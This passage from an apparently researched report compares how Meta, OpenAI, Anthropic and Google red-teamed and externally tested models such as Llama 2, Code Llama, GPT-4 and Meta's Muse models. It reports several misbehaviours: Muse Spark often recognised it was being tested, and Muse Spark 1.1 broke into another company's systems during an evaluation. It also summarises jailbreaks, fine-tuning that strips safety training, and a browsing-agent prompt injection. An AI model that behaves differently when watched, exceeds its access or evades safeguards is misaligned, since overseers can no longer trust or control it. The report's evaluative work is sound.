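Touvron and colleagues repeatedly warn readers to interpret these results carefully, because the set of prompts was limited, the guidelines and the raters' judgements were subjective, and the content standards were likely to favour Llama 2-Chat. That likely bias is a serious problem for the comparison with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow its own policies. If the two companies disagreed about when medical advice needs a disclaimer, for instance, ChatGPT could lose points for following OpenAI's policy.

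Meta also collected the prompts using the same risk categories it had used in training, much as Google tested LaMDA on conversations from the same collection it used to train the model. The results are therefore better evidence that Llama 2-Chat followed Meta's rules than that it was safer than its competitors.

The results also apply only to Llama 2-Chat. Meta also published the weights of the pre-trained models, which had not had this safety training. On an automated test of toxic language about minority groups, the largest pre-trained model produced toxic text 24.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.01 per cent for its chat version. Meta had avoided filtering its training data aggressively, partly so that the models could learn to recognise hate speech. It told developers to add their own safeguards before using the pre-trained models.

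### Weapons and other languages

Meta tested whether its models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, but reported only that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". It did not describe the prompts, the testers or how it judged the answers.

"Marginal" could mean that Llama 2 offered little more than a search engine would, or that it gave dangerous answers to only a few prompts. The difference matters because a single accurate answer could greatly help someone trying to build a weapon, even if the model refused a hundred other requests. OpenAI's red teamers had compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines, so readers of its system card at least knew what kind of help the testers had looked for. Meta's list of its red teamers' fields includes cybersecurity but not chemistry, biology or nuclear science, though the list is incomplete and specialists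 in those fields may still have taken part.

Meta's conclusion is still plausible. Llama 2 was clearly weaker than GPT-4, scoring 68.9 per cent on a broad test of knowledge where GPT-4 scored 86.4, and OpenAI's experts had found even GPT-4 vague or wrong when they asked for instructions with many steps. The statement that Meta had mitigated the findings is less reassuring for a model with publicly downloadable weights, because other people could undo the mitigations.

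The red teamers also looked only for harmful answers in English. They wrote some prompts in other languages because this is a known way of getting past safeguards. Almost 90 per cent of the training data was in English, and German was the next most common language that Meta identified, at 0.17 per cent. The model was therefore probably less able to give dangerous help in other languages, but its safety training may also have worked less well in them. Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that harmful or biased answers might remain, particularly outside English.

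Meta asked developers to do their own safety testing for each application before launching it, and published a guide to help them. Developers are better placed to test for some problems. A company that builds a Spanish-language tutor for children knows what its users will ask, and Meta could not have tested every such product. But a small company would find it hard to assemble anything like Meta's red teams, and nobody was checking whether it had tested its product.

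### The delayed 34B model and Code Llama

Meta trained Llama 2 in four sizes, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, but held back the 34-billion version. In a footnote, Touvron and colleagues attributed the delay to "a lack of time to sufficiently red team". This is the best evidence that Meta treated red teaming as a condition for release and did not assume that testing one size would cover the others. It also suggests that the company was under time pressure, since it released the other three models without waiting for the fourth.

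Meta did not explain in the footnote what red-teaming would have been sufficient. It had already tested the 34-billion-parameter model on its benchmarks and had raters compare it with other chatbots. Without a stated standard, outsiders cannot tell how close the model was to passing, or by how much the other three models had passed.

The next month, in August 2023, Meta released Code Llama, a family of models for writing computer programs, in sizes of 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) explains that Meta started from the Llama 2 weights of the same sizes and trained them on another 500 billion tokens (short pieces of text), mostly code. The 34-billion-parameter version was therefore built from the model Meta had held back, but the extra training made it substantially different, so it needed its own testing.

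This time Meta used only its own staff. It held three exercises with 25 employees, including experts in malware and offensive security, who had also taken part in the Llama 2 exercises. A smaller group than Llama 2's made sense for a more specialised model, and these employees were well qualified to judge dangerous code. But the testing was less external than it had been for Llama 2.

The testers paid particular attention to requests that could have either a harmful or a legitimate purpose. Code Llama refused to help write ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. But it agreed to write a script that encrypts every file in a user's home directory, which is much of what ransomware does. Refusing all such requests would deny help to people who want to protect their own files, so it is hard to say how the model should have responded.

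Some of the malware experts doubted that the danger was great. One said that malicious code was already easy to find online and that writing it was not usually the main obstacle for an expert. Another was more worried about unskilled attackers, who could use a model to improve a script step by step. Rozière and colleagues published these opinions, which partly show how the testers reached their judgements. Meta had published nothing comparable about Llama 2 and weapons.

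Meta also used the red teamers' prompts to compare Code Llama with ChatGPT. It selected prompts that asked for malicious code, collected answers from both models and scored them with Llama 2's safety reward model. Code Llama's answers tended to score as safer. However, Meta had trained the instruction-following version of Code Llama partly on data from Llama 2, including answers selected by a reward model, so the scoring was likely to favor its answers over ChatGPT's regardless of any actual difference in safety. It would have been fairer to have a few independent security experts judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

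## What testing before release can show when weights are public

After Meta published the weights of Llama 2, it could improve later models but not the copies people had already downloaded. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ran their chatbots on their own servers and could keep correcting them after launch. Problems that Meta's testers missed were therefore harder to fix. Anyone could also retrain the model, and the testers' results might not hold for the retrained version.

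### A hosted model and a downloaded one

Suppose two companies release equally capable models on the same day. One runs its model as a chatbot on its own servers, and the other publishes its model's weights. A month later, somebody finds a prompt that gets both models to help with fraud.

The first company receives every request, so it can use one filter to block questions and another to block answers. It can also track behaviour over time, since someone who tries two hundred variations on the same forbidden subject probably has a purpose beyond curiosity. Once it learns of the trick, it can block that wording within hours, retrain the model over the next few weeks and close the accounts of people who misused it. If the problem is serious enough, it can withdraw the model.

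Meta has this kind of control over Muse, an AI agent it launched in September 2026. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* describes a flaw for which Meta paid a $90,000 reward. A malicious web page could imitate messages from the agent's browsing tool and get the agent to do things its safeguards should have prevented. Meta says its classifiers now detect the original attack and 100 variations. There is no independent check of that claim, but Meta could make the fix itself.

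The second company doesn't see the fraudster's request. It can offer a filter along with the weights, and many businesses will use it, but the fraudster can leave it out. The company can publish a corrected model, but the old one will still work on every computer that has a copy. The licence may prohibit fraud, but the company would have to find out about the fraud before it could enforce the licence.

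Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can add filters and monitor use much as a developer can. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven such hosts for Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026. The hosts' safeguards protect ordinary users, but someone banned by one host can try another or run the model at home. Even Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, runs on two desktop computers.

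A company that hosts its model can release it with some doubts and learn from how people use it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. A mistake does more harm in an open-weight release than in a hosted one, which is a good reason to test for longer first.

Google had outside groups test Gemini Ultra mostly with its filters on, as chatbot users would encounter it. For a downloadable model, it is more important to know what a competent person could get it to do after removing the filters and retraining it. Tests of the model's knowledge and skills are more useful for this than tests of whether it refuses requests, because removing a model's refusals doesn't by itself teach it how to make something. But users can also teach a model new material or connect it to other tools, so even a good capability test can go out of date.

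### The version Meta tested and the versions it released

Most of the safety results Meta published for Llama 2 are about Llama 2-Chat, the dialogue version. They include a fall in successful attacks during red teaming and a comparison with ChatGPT on adversarial prompts. Meta also released the pre-trained models, but for these it mainly reported results from automated benchmarks of truthfulness, toxic language and social bias.

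The largest pre-trained Llama 2 model produced toxic text more often than the largest model in the first LLaMA family, which did so 21.8 per cent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version also produced it more often than its predecessor. But Meta observed that models trained on lightly filtered data needed fewer examples to learn safe behaviour later.

Meta's advice to add safeguards before using the pre-trained models made sense for a company building a customer-service assistant. But someone who wanted a model without safety training could download the pre-trained version, which had none. OpenAI's experts had not focused on the pre-trained version of GPT-4 either, but that gap mattered less because the public couldn't get that version.

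Users could retrain the chat model too, and researchers found in 2023 that they could cheaply remove the safety training of such models. Meta's results for Llama 2-Chat therefore apply to the model as Meta supplied it. The results are still useful, because most people who get bad medical advice from a chatbot have not tampered with it, but they are much weaker evidence about deliberate misuse. To learn more about misuse, Meta would have needed to red-team the pre-trained models and a version retrained to comply with harmful requests. Two months before Llama 2 came out, Shevlane and colleagues had recommended tests that involve fine-tuning.

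### Testing by the public after release

Meta responds to such concerns partly by arguing that publishing a model lets many more outsiders test it. When it released Llama 2, it argued that an open approach would draw on the knowledge of the wider AI community and make the models safer. InfoCom's *Ο Zuckerberg προειδοποιεί κατά της συγκέντρωσης ισχύος στην εποχή της AI* (2026) summarises a similar argument by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that wide use of advanced AI lets more people and organisations find weaknesses and protect systems.

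People who download a model can choose their own questions, fine-tune the model, examine its internal workings and publish without the developer's permission. Almost no outside tester of GPT-4 or Gemini had these freedoms. ARC Evals, for example, wanted to fine-tune GPT-4 but couldn't. A downloaded model also stays the same, so another researcher can repeat an experiment years later, whereas a company may change a hosted model before anyone has checked the first result.

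When weights are public, a very large number of people can test the model. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) mentions millions of download requests for Llama 2. But most of the people who made those requests probably were not looking for dangerous behaviour, and none had to report what they found.

The main objection is that their findings come too late to stop the release. If a chemist discovers a month after publication that a model gives accurate instructions for making a poison, the developer can improve its next model and hosting companies can add a filter, but nobody can remove the instructions from the copies already in use. If the model were available only through its developer's servers, the chemist could tell the company privately and wait for a fix before publishing. No fix will reach every copy of an open-weight model, so publishing the finding may help people who want to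 make the poison.

The value of finding a flaw after release depends on the harm it could cause. If a model tends to insult a particular group, most businesses using it will gladly install a better version, so a late finding can still do a lot of good. Late findings are much less useful when a single misuse could be catastrophic and the person attempting it has no reason to update. Public testing is therefore a good argument for releasing models whose worst uses are tolerable, but the developer has to find out before release whether its model is one of them.

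Meta expected businesses that build on Llama 3, released in 2024, to do their own testing, as it had with Llama 2. According to the 2024 edition of the guide, these businesses are responsible for assessing the risks of their own products. Meta recommends that they fine-tune a pre-trained model before using it and add Llama Guard 2, a safety filter. In the guide's example, a user asks how a Ponzi scheme operates. A full answer could help a fraudster run one or a potential victim avoid one, and how cautious the model should be depends on the product and its audience.

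NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer*, a page about a later Meta model, likewise recommends application-specific tests, because no developer can test for every use. But leaving these tests to the person who downloads the model depends on that person wanting it to be safe, and a fraudster will not follow the guide.

A developer could get some of the benefits of public testing earlier by giving selected outsiders the weights a few weeks before everyone else. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-2. Meta gave a benchmarking company access to Muse Glimmer before its public release, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). The company was testing the model's capabilities rather than its dangers, but a similar arrangement could work for safety testers.

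### Measuring risk against existing tools

A defender of open weights can also argue that tests should compare the model with what people already have. Kapoor and colleagues developed this argument in 2024 and call the difference marginal risk. If a model explains something dangerous that anyone can find with a search engine in ten minutes, publishing the model adds little danger, even though a red teamer would record a failure. By this reasoning, finding such a failure late also matters less, because finding it earlier would have prevented little harm.

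Comparing a model with what people can already find online is more useful than only counting its bad answers. OpenAI's experts had already compared GPT-4 with search engines, and Meta made a similar comparison central to its tests of whether Llama 3.1 could help with weapons. *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) describes how Meta tested whether the model would help people of low or moderate skill plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack, compared with using the internet. The tests covered several stages of an attack, and specialists reviewed the outputs. Meta also considered whether connecting the model to other tools would make a difference. It found no meaningful increase in what an attacker could do.

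This was far more informative than Meta's statement that its findings on Llama 2 and weapons were "marginal", because "marginal" now had a definite meaning. But Meta did not say in the announcement how many people took part, how large an increase would have counted as meaningful, or whether it had tested a version retrained to comply with harmful requests. The last omission matters most for an open-weight model, since refusals during the test could make the model look less helpful to an attacker than a modified copy.

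Marginal risk also depends heavily on the baseline, which could be the internet, other open-weight models or the best hosted chatbot. Comparing a model with a hosted chatbot is misleading if the chatbot's owner monitors users and can ban them, because an attacker who downloads an equally capable model avoids the monitoring and the bans.

Each open-weight release also changes the baseline against which the next one is judged. Suppose each new model makes some dangerous task 5 per cent easier than the previous one did. Every developer can truthfully say that its release changed little, but after ten releases the task is about 63 per cent easier. Comparing each model with the situation before the first release would show this total increase, but it would also attribute to the latest developer risks that others created. It seems best to publish both comparisons.

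A comparison on the day of release can't account for better tools and fine-tuning methods that appear later. A company that hosts its model can repeat the comparison and tighten its safeguards if the result changes, but once people have downloaded the weights, a repeat can only inform decisions about the next model.

### Meta's outside testing from Llama 3.1 to Muse

Meta's testing of Llama 3.1 also addressed other weaknesses in its testing of Llama 2. The Llama 2 testers had looked for harmful answers only in English. Llama 3.1 supported eight languages, and its red team included multilingual specialists who knew particular markets. Meta also worked with experts on child safety. It confirmed that internal and external experts had red-teamed the model before release, but again did not name the external ones in its announcement.

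In 2025 Meta introduced formal conditions for release in its Frontier AI Framework. The thresholds were based on marginal risk, meaning whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. Meta still decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. The model card for Llama 4, released that April, describes red teaming with subject experts but does not name them or report their findings separately.

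Meta then stopped publishing weights for more than a year. The original Muse Spark was available only as a hosted model, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. The dates of the Muse Spark versions below come from Laurent's *Meta Muse Spark 1.3 Multimodal Reasoning Evaluation Guide* (2026), and Muse Glimmer's size and licence come from Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The stronger Muse Wonder models remain on Meta's own services, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026).

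| Model | Release in 2026 | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | No |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | No |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | Not at first; a version with extra safety training followed on 15 October as Muse Spark Open |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Yes; 30 billion parameters, Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | No |
| Muse Wonder | By October | No |

Meta published much more about the testing of the original Muse Spark than it had about Llama 4. On launch day, it promised to report the test results, its reasons for releasing the model and where its evaluations had fallen short. The resulting *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, almost three weeks later.

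This time Meta named its outside testers. One of them, the independent evaluator Apollo Research, found that Muse Spark often recognised that it was being tested, at the highest rate Apollo had observed in any model. This makes good results less trustworthy, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Meta then investigated and found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or had influenced the decision to launch. Meta ran this follow-up itself, but it did publish an outsider's unwelcome finding, which Google had not clearly done for the first Gemini models.

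An external red team also found a handful of working jailbreaks. Meta fixed most of them in Meta AI, its chatbot, before launch. If Meta made those fixes in the software around the model, they would not have applied to downloaded copies of the model.

The security firm Irregular tested Muse Spark's hacking skills with its own private challenges, as it describes in *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*, Meta confirmed in August 2026 that a later version, Muse Spark 1.1, had broken into another company's systems during a test by Irregular, after a configuration error gave the model internet access.

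The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* reports that Meta's own scientists tested Muse Spark with PropensityBench, a safety test that university researchers had helped to develop. A mention of an outside organisation therefore doesn't always mean that outsiders did the testing.

The report on the original model also shows how much a safety decision can depend on hosting. Before adding safeguards, Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological dangers. Under its updated framework, Meta could deploy the model only after reducing the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". It reduced the risk by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, detecting people who repeatedly tried to misuse it, and monitoring possible attackers over longer periods. Only the trained refusals would remain in a downloaded copy, and users might remove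 them.

Six months later, Meta published the weights of a newer version as Muse Spark Open. It gave the model extra safety training because people can modify and deploy such models independently, as Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) explains. On the same day, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced support for two methods of retraining it. Meta said the model met the framework's thresholds for release. It pointed readers to a model card for the results and said a full evaluation report would follow "soon". It named no outside tester in the announcement.

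Meta also did not explain there how the model had met the thresholds without the monitoring that helped justify the first Muse Spark's release. Meta may have concluded that the extra training was enough, in which case the decision relies on a safeguard that users can try to undo. It may have found that the model's underlying capabilities were less dangerous than the original version's. Or it may have judged that other open-weight models already offered attackers as much help.

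Meta's April report provides some evidence for the last possibility. It compared the original Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tests of the steps that an attacker would find hardest. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on the chemical tests, and the best open model scored 53.3. On the biological tests, Muse Spark scored 50.0, slightly below the best open model's 56.3. Both scored 92.0 on the practical steps of carrying out an attack. Publishing Muse Spark might therefore have added fairly little risk beyond that model's, except perhaps in chemistry. But the other two open models scored much lower on every test, so this conclusion depends on how easily attackers could already obtain and use the best one.

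Independent evaluators could check such a comparison before the next release if they had enough time and access. Zuckerberg has proposed giving the US government checkpoints of new models during training, so that it can test them and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure early. He opposes a rigid process and review timeline for every model, according to AFP's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026). Early checkpoints could give testers more time than a short review at the end, but they may differ considerably from the finished model. For open weights, someone would still need to test the final version early enough to postpone publication.

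## The four developers' testing compared part by part

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all involved outsiders in testing GPT-4, Claude, Llama 2 and Gemini Ultra before release. The table compares the arrangements. Anthropic published less about the testing of any single model, so its column covers both its work with biosecurity experts and ARC Evals' tests of Claude 1.3 and Claude 2. The Gemini column covers the independent groups that tested Ultra, but not the much larger number of people who tried Gemini Advanced. "Not disclosed" means the developer did not include the information in its account of the testing.

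| | GPT-4 | Claude and Claude 2 | Llama 2 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the testers | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
| Degree of independence | Invited specialists; ARC Evals as independent evaluator | Invited biosecurity specialists; ARC Evals as independent evaluator | Contracted testers working alongside employees | Mostly independent evaluators, on subjects Google set |
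| Version tested | Several pre-release versions, the earliest with minimal safeguards | Biosecurity: not disclosed. ARC Evals: Claude 1.3 and Claude 2 | Successive versions of Llama 2-Chat | December 2023 checkpoint, after safety fine-tuning |
| Access | Black-box; no fine-tuning for ARC Evals | Biosecurity: secure interface without the public product's monitoring | Conversations with the model | Black-box; filters on by default, some of them adjustable |
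| Duration | Within the seven months before release | Biosecurity: more than 150 hours over six months | Not disclosed | "A number of weeks" |
| Pay | Cybersecurity experts worked under contract | Biosecurity: not disclosed | Meta hired contract workers and vendors; rates not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Who wrote the findings | OpenAI; ARC Evals wrote its own report | Anthropic; ARC Evals wrote its own report | Meta | The groups, in reports to Google |
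| What was published | Findings by subject, with examples; 41 testers' names; ARC Evals' results | General conclusions on biosecurity; ARC Evals' results for Claude 1.3 | Common attacks and overall failure rates; nothing separate on outsiders | Subjects and procedure; no names or findings |
| Documented effect on release | OpenAI used testers' prompts in refusal training | Anthropic changed its training and added filters | Meta retrained the model on successful attacks and delayed the 34B version | Google held Ultra back while red teaming continued |

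### Control, access and effects

All four developers chose their own testers but gave them different amounts of control. Google ranks near the top for letting outside groups design their own tests, giving them more freedom than OpenAI gave its experts. It ranks at the bottom for what the public can learn from the tests, while OpenAI published much more of what its testers found. ARC Evals was the only group that both designed its tests and published its own results, and it examined a single danger. Meta mentioned no outside group that was free to do either.

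Testers also received different model versions and levels of access, which affects how far a reassuring result can be trusted. In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 AI Lab Watch blog post, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argues that evaluators should get somewhat deeper access than users will. If a specialist with extra access cannot get a model to do something dangerous, an ordinary user probably can't either. He suggests that during testing, developers should either switch off each safeguard (such as refusal training or a filter) or claim openly that users cannot get round it.

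OpenAI came closest to this standard, because its experts could use an early GPT-4 with minimal safeguards. Anthropic switched off its monitoring for the biosecurity experts, but did not say how much safety training the model had. Google's groups got Ultra only after safety fine-tuning. Stein-Perlman wants evaluators to have much deeper access when somebody might steal or publish the weights. Meta was going to publish Llama 2's weights, but the only testing it described was conversations with the chat version.

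The durations are hard to compare because some are calendar time and others are hours of work. Anthropic's 150 hours equal about four weeks of full-time work for one person, although the company spread them over six months. Google's "number of weeks" could mean more or less work than that, depending on how many people each group had.

There is little information about external testers' pay at any of the four developers. According to AI Lab Watch, METR (formerly ARC Evals) said on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had given it computing credits to support its research. Such credits make an evaluator mildly dependent on the companies financially, but without them it might have to pay to test a company's product on the public's behalf.

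Meta's delay of the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 is the clearest case of red teaming affecting a release date, even though Meta's testers had the least documented independence. Google also held back Gemini Ultra in December 2023 while outsiders were still red-teaming it. Both companies were waiting for tests to finish. There is no clear case among the four models of a developer postponing a release because of an outsider's findings.

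### Why the headcounts cannot be ranked

OpenAI reported more than 50 experts, Meta more than 350 people and Google "a small set" of groups. These figures count different things, so they don't show that Meta did the most external testing. OpenAI counted people it invited for their expertise. Meta's figure includes an unknown number of its own employees. Meta could have had fewer external testers than OpenAI if 40 of the 350 were outsiders, or about six times as many if 300 were. Google counted organisations, each of which could have assigned one person to the work or twenty.

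The amount of work per person also varies widely. AI Lab Watch estimates that an external red teamer typically spends about 10 hours with a model. At that rate, 50 experts would work 500 hours in total. If five groups each assigned two people to test a model full-time for six weeks, those ten people would work about 2,400 hours, nearly five times as much.

Counting the hours of testing would be better than counting the testers, but it still wouldn't show what the testers were able to judge. A chemist who can check a recipe for a nerve agent is no better than anyone else at noticing that the model gives worse legal advice to people with foreign names. The number of testers is most useful for comparing one developer's exercises over time, if the developer counts the same kind of people each time.

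### DEF CON, August 2023

The largest public test of 2023 shows the same problem. At the hacker conference DEF CON in Las Vegas, 2,244 people tried to break language models from eight developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Cohere, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Stability AI. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence ran the event on a platform from the data company Scale AI. KQED reported from the conference that the organisers wanted to open up the red teaming that companies do internally to people who might use AI very differently.

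According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, each contestant had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks on a *Jeopardy!*-style board, and the winners received a graphics card. Getting a model to make false claims about a historical political figure earned 20 points, and getting it to show bias against a particular group earned 50.

The organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* lists 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages, slightly fewer than the figures in the press release. Each person averaged about eight conversations and 73 messages, including the models' replies. If every contestant used one full session, they spent about 1,870 hours in total, or roughly 234 hours on each of the eight models, not much more than the 150 hours Anthropic spent with its biosecurity experts on one subject.

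DEF CON had an important advantage over the developers' own tests, because people with no stake in any of the models attempted tasks from the same board on all of them. Meta, by contrast, had compared Llama 2 with ChatGPT using its own prompts and rules. By taking part, all four developers also showed that by August 2023 they were willing to let the public attack their models at an organised event.

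The event shows much less about testing before release, because the models were already on the market. CyberScoop reported that it revealed wide gaps in the models' safety systems. Such a gap could mean that a developer's earlier testers missed a weakness, or that they found it and the developer failed to fix it or chose to accept it. The contestants could not tell which had happened by attacking the finished model.

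The subjects were limited too. The organisers focused on the accuracy of information, privacy and harm to society, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). These subjects overlap with the everyday harms that Meta's red teams looked for, but very little with ARC Evals' work on autonomous replication. A contest for points also rewards quick successes. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) describes how, for the next year's event, the organisers had participants practise reporting flaws in a single model instead of looking for one-off prompts that worked on several models.

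### The Foundation Model Transparency Index, October 2023

Two months after DEF CON, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton published *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scored ten developers on what they had made public. It asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's main model, using only information public by 15 September 2023. Pairs of researchers agreed on 85 per cent of the answers before discussing the rest. The companies then had two weeks to object. Eight did, and their scores rose by an average of 1.25 points.

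Four of the 100 indicators cover evaluation by third parties, which the researchers define as organisations "significantly or fully independent of the developer". The totals below for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are sums of their individual scores.

| Developer and model | Total out of 100 | Third party evaluated capabilities | Third party evaluated risks | Third party can evaluate limitations | Third party can evaluate safeguards |
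|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 2 | 54 | No | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 48 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google, PaLM 2 | 40 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | 36 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Meta had the highest total of all ten companies, but only one of the four points for third-party evaluation. OpenAI had three. Meta's total was high largely because it disclosed more about the data, labour and computing power behind Llama 2, which account for 32 indicators. Without those 32, OpenAI would have 41 points, Meta 40, Google 34 and Anthropic 31. Anthropic ranks above Meta on external testing, despite its lower total.

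The indicators for capabilities and risks are more informative because they require an actual evaluation with public results. The one for limitations requires only that somebody could do an evaluation, for instance through an API without rules against it, and all four companies got that point. The last column covers a similar question about safeguards. Meta's "no" there is odd, because anyone could download Llama 2 with and without its safety training and compare the two.

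The scores still don't show who had outside testers before release. Some indicators on harm require the developer to publish its results by the release date, but those for third-party evaluation don't, so a developer could earn the points with a test that outsiders ran months later. A developer could also lose a point by keeping a thorough test secret. Google's score is for PaLM 2 and doesn't cover Gemini, which came out two months after the scores.

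### The review before the Bletchley summit

In the same month, researchers also compared what the companies promised to do. Before hosting an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. They did so on 27 October 2023, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. On the same day, the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, its own list of good practices in nine areas.

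The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge then published a comparison of the two, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, in which Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues broke the government's list into 42 practices. Fifteen researchers gave each company two points for a practice its policy clearly met, one for a practice it might meet and none for a practice it did not meet, for a maximum of 84 points. At least two people checked every score.

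Anthropic scored 82 per cent, Google DeepMind 75, OpenAI 74 and Meta 48. The gap between Google DeepMind and OpenAI is about one point out of 84, too small to be meaningful because two careful readers can disagree about a single practice. Meta's much lower score is a real difference, but it lost points mainly on weight security and misuse prevention, and both losses reflect its decision to let people download its models. Anthropic did well partly because it was the only one of the companies that had already published a policy for increasing its precautions as its models became more capable.

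Within a few weeks, Meta thus finished first in the transparency index and last in the policy review. Publishing weights gained it points for openness in the index but lost it points for control in the review. Neither result measures how well the 350 people who tested Llama 2 did their work.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues scored written policies, which can differ from what a company does, and they gave no separate score for external testing. The policies appeared after GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 had come out, so they are better evidence of the companies' plans for later models than of how those three were tested. They did find that none of the companies met the practice of inviting outside parties to assess their training data.

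The government's list may itself have been weak on this subject. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, describes most of the government's requests as fine but says independent risk assessments were "glaringly missing". This may be a little harsh, since the Leverhulme reviewers took points off Amazon partly because it had not committed to third-party auditing. But a general commitment to audits is much weaker than a requirement that an independent group assess each model's risks before release.

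### The claim that companies hardly used external evaluators

The following year, Stein-Perlman, who co-wrote the Leverhulme review, wrote in his AI Lab Watch post that many people in AI safety were wrong to believe METR had continuing access to the main companies' models before release. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. METR's website described its earlier work with the companies as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal agreements on access.

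His criticism applies only to dangerous-capability evaluations, which he separates from external red teaming. He defines an external evaluator as one that brings a team expert at drawing out a model's abilities, with partly automated tests that may have taken 10,000 hours to develop. Most of OpenAI's 50 experts and all of Meta's known outside testers fall outside this definition.

The original post omitted the outside testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google had described in its technical report. Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed this out, and Stein-Perlman apologised and corrected the post. The corrected version says that Google shared both Gemini Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro with outside groups, apparently including Britain's AI Safety Institute, and published high-level results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

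He still considered the access shallow, because the groups got models with safety training and could not fine-tune them. He also objected that Ultra came with its safety filters, although some testers could in fact weaken or turn off some of them. His main complaint still holds after that correction, but it applies less well to Google than the post's title suggests. OpenAI was the first developer in this comparison to work with METR, yet he listed its external evaluation before release as "currently nothing". Google had overtaken OpenAI in this respect within about a year of GPT-4's release, judging by the public evidence available to him.

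A reply to the post relays an objection from an unnamed person at one of the companies, who said external evaluators were very slow and the company was far better at getting the most out of its own models. This is second-hand, but plausible for evaluators with limited access. It is a weak reason to do without them, because even a skilled internal team can't give the public an independent opinion.

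### The latest measurements

More recent scorecards show a different order. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29, half its previous score. Among the six companies that have taken part in all three editions, Meta fell from first place in 2023 to last and OpenAI from second to fifth, while Anthropic rose from fourth to second.

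The researchers had rewritten the indicators, so part of the decline may come from harder questions. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (October 2026) also recommends caution for this reason.

Two of the new indicators are about outside testing. One requires a company to disclose which outside organisations evaluated the model before release, and the other requires it to disclose whom it contracted to evaluate risks. The condition "before release" fixes a weakness of the 2023 edition. But the 2023 indicator required public results, while the new ones require only the evaluators' identities, so a company could now meet them by naming a respected evaluator and keeping the evaluator's report secret.

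Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let third parties evaluate their models before release. OpenAI earned a point that Anthropic missed on only two indicators, which covered rewards for reporting flaws and how long the company keeps users' data. Anthropic must therefore have done at least as well as OpenAI on both indicators about outside testing. Google, OpenAI and Meta wrote their own reports, but the researchers compiled Anthropic's from public information because Anthropic had not submitted one. Companies that write their own generally score considerably higher, so Anthropic's result is fairly strong.

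The edition covered Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 and OpenAI's o3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). It therefore does not reflect that Google named some of Gemini 3's outside evaluators in November 2025, or that Meta named Muse Spark's in April 2026.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a newer comparison, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in July. It gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C+ for risk assessment, and Meta a D+. The institute explains in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that OpenAI was slightly ahead of the others in this category because it ran a wider range of evaluations and worked with external testers in more varied ways.

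The risk assessment grade combines six indicators and covers companies' own tests as well as those by outsiders, so it is only a rough measure of external testing. Still, it suggests that Google has caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic, which invited independent evaluators earlier, and that Meta remains behind all three. The C+ was the highest risk assessment grade among the nine companies in the index.

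## Why the developers' practices diverged

By July 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic had brought in outside specialists and an independent evaluator, Meta had hired contract workers and vendors, and Google had relied mostly on its own employees. Seven explanations could account for these differences, but most are inferences because the companies have said little about their motives. Google, for example, does not seem to have explained why it launched Bard without having outside specialists red-team it.

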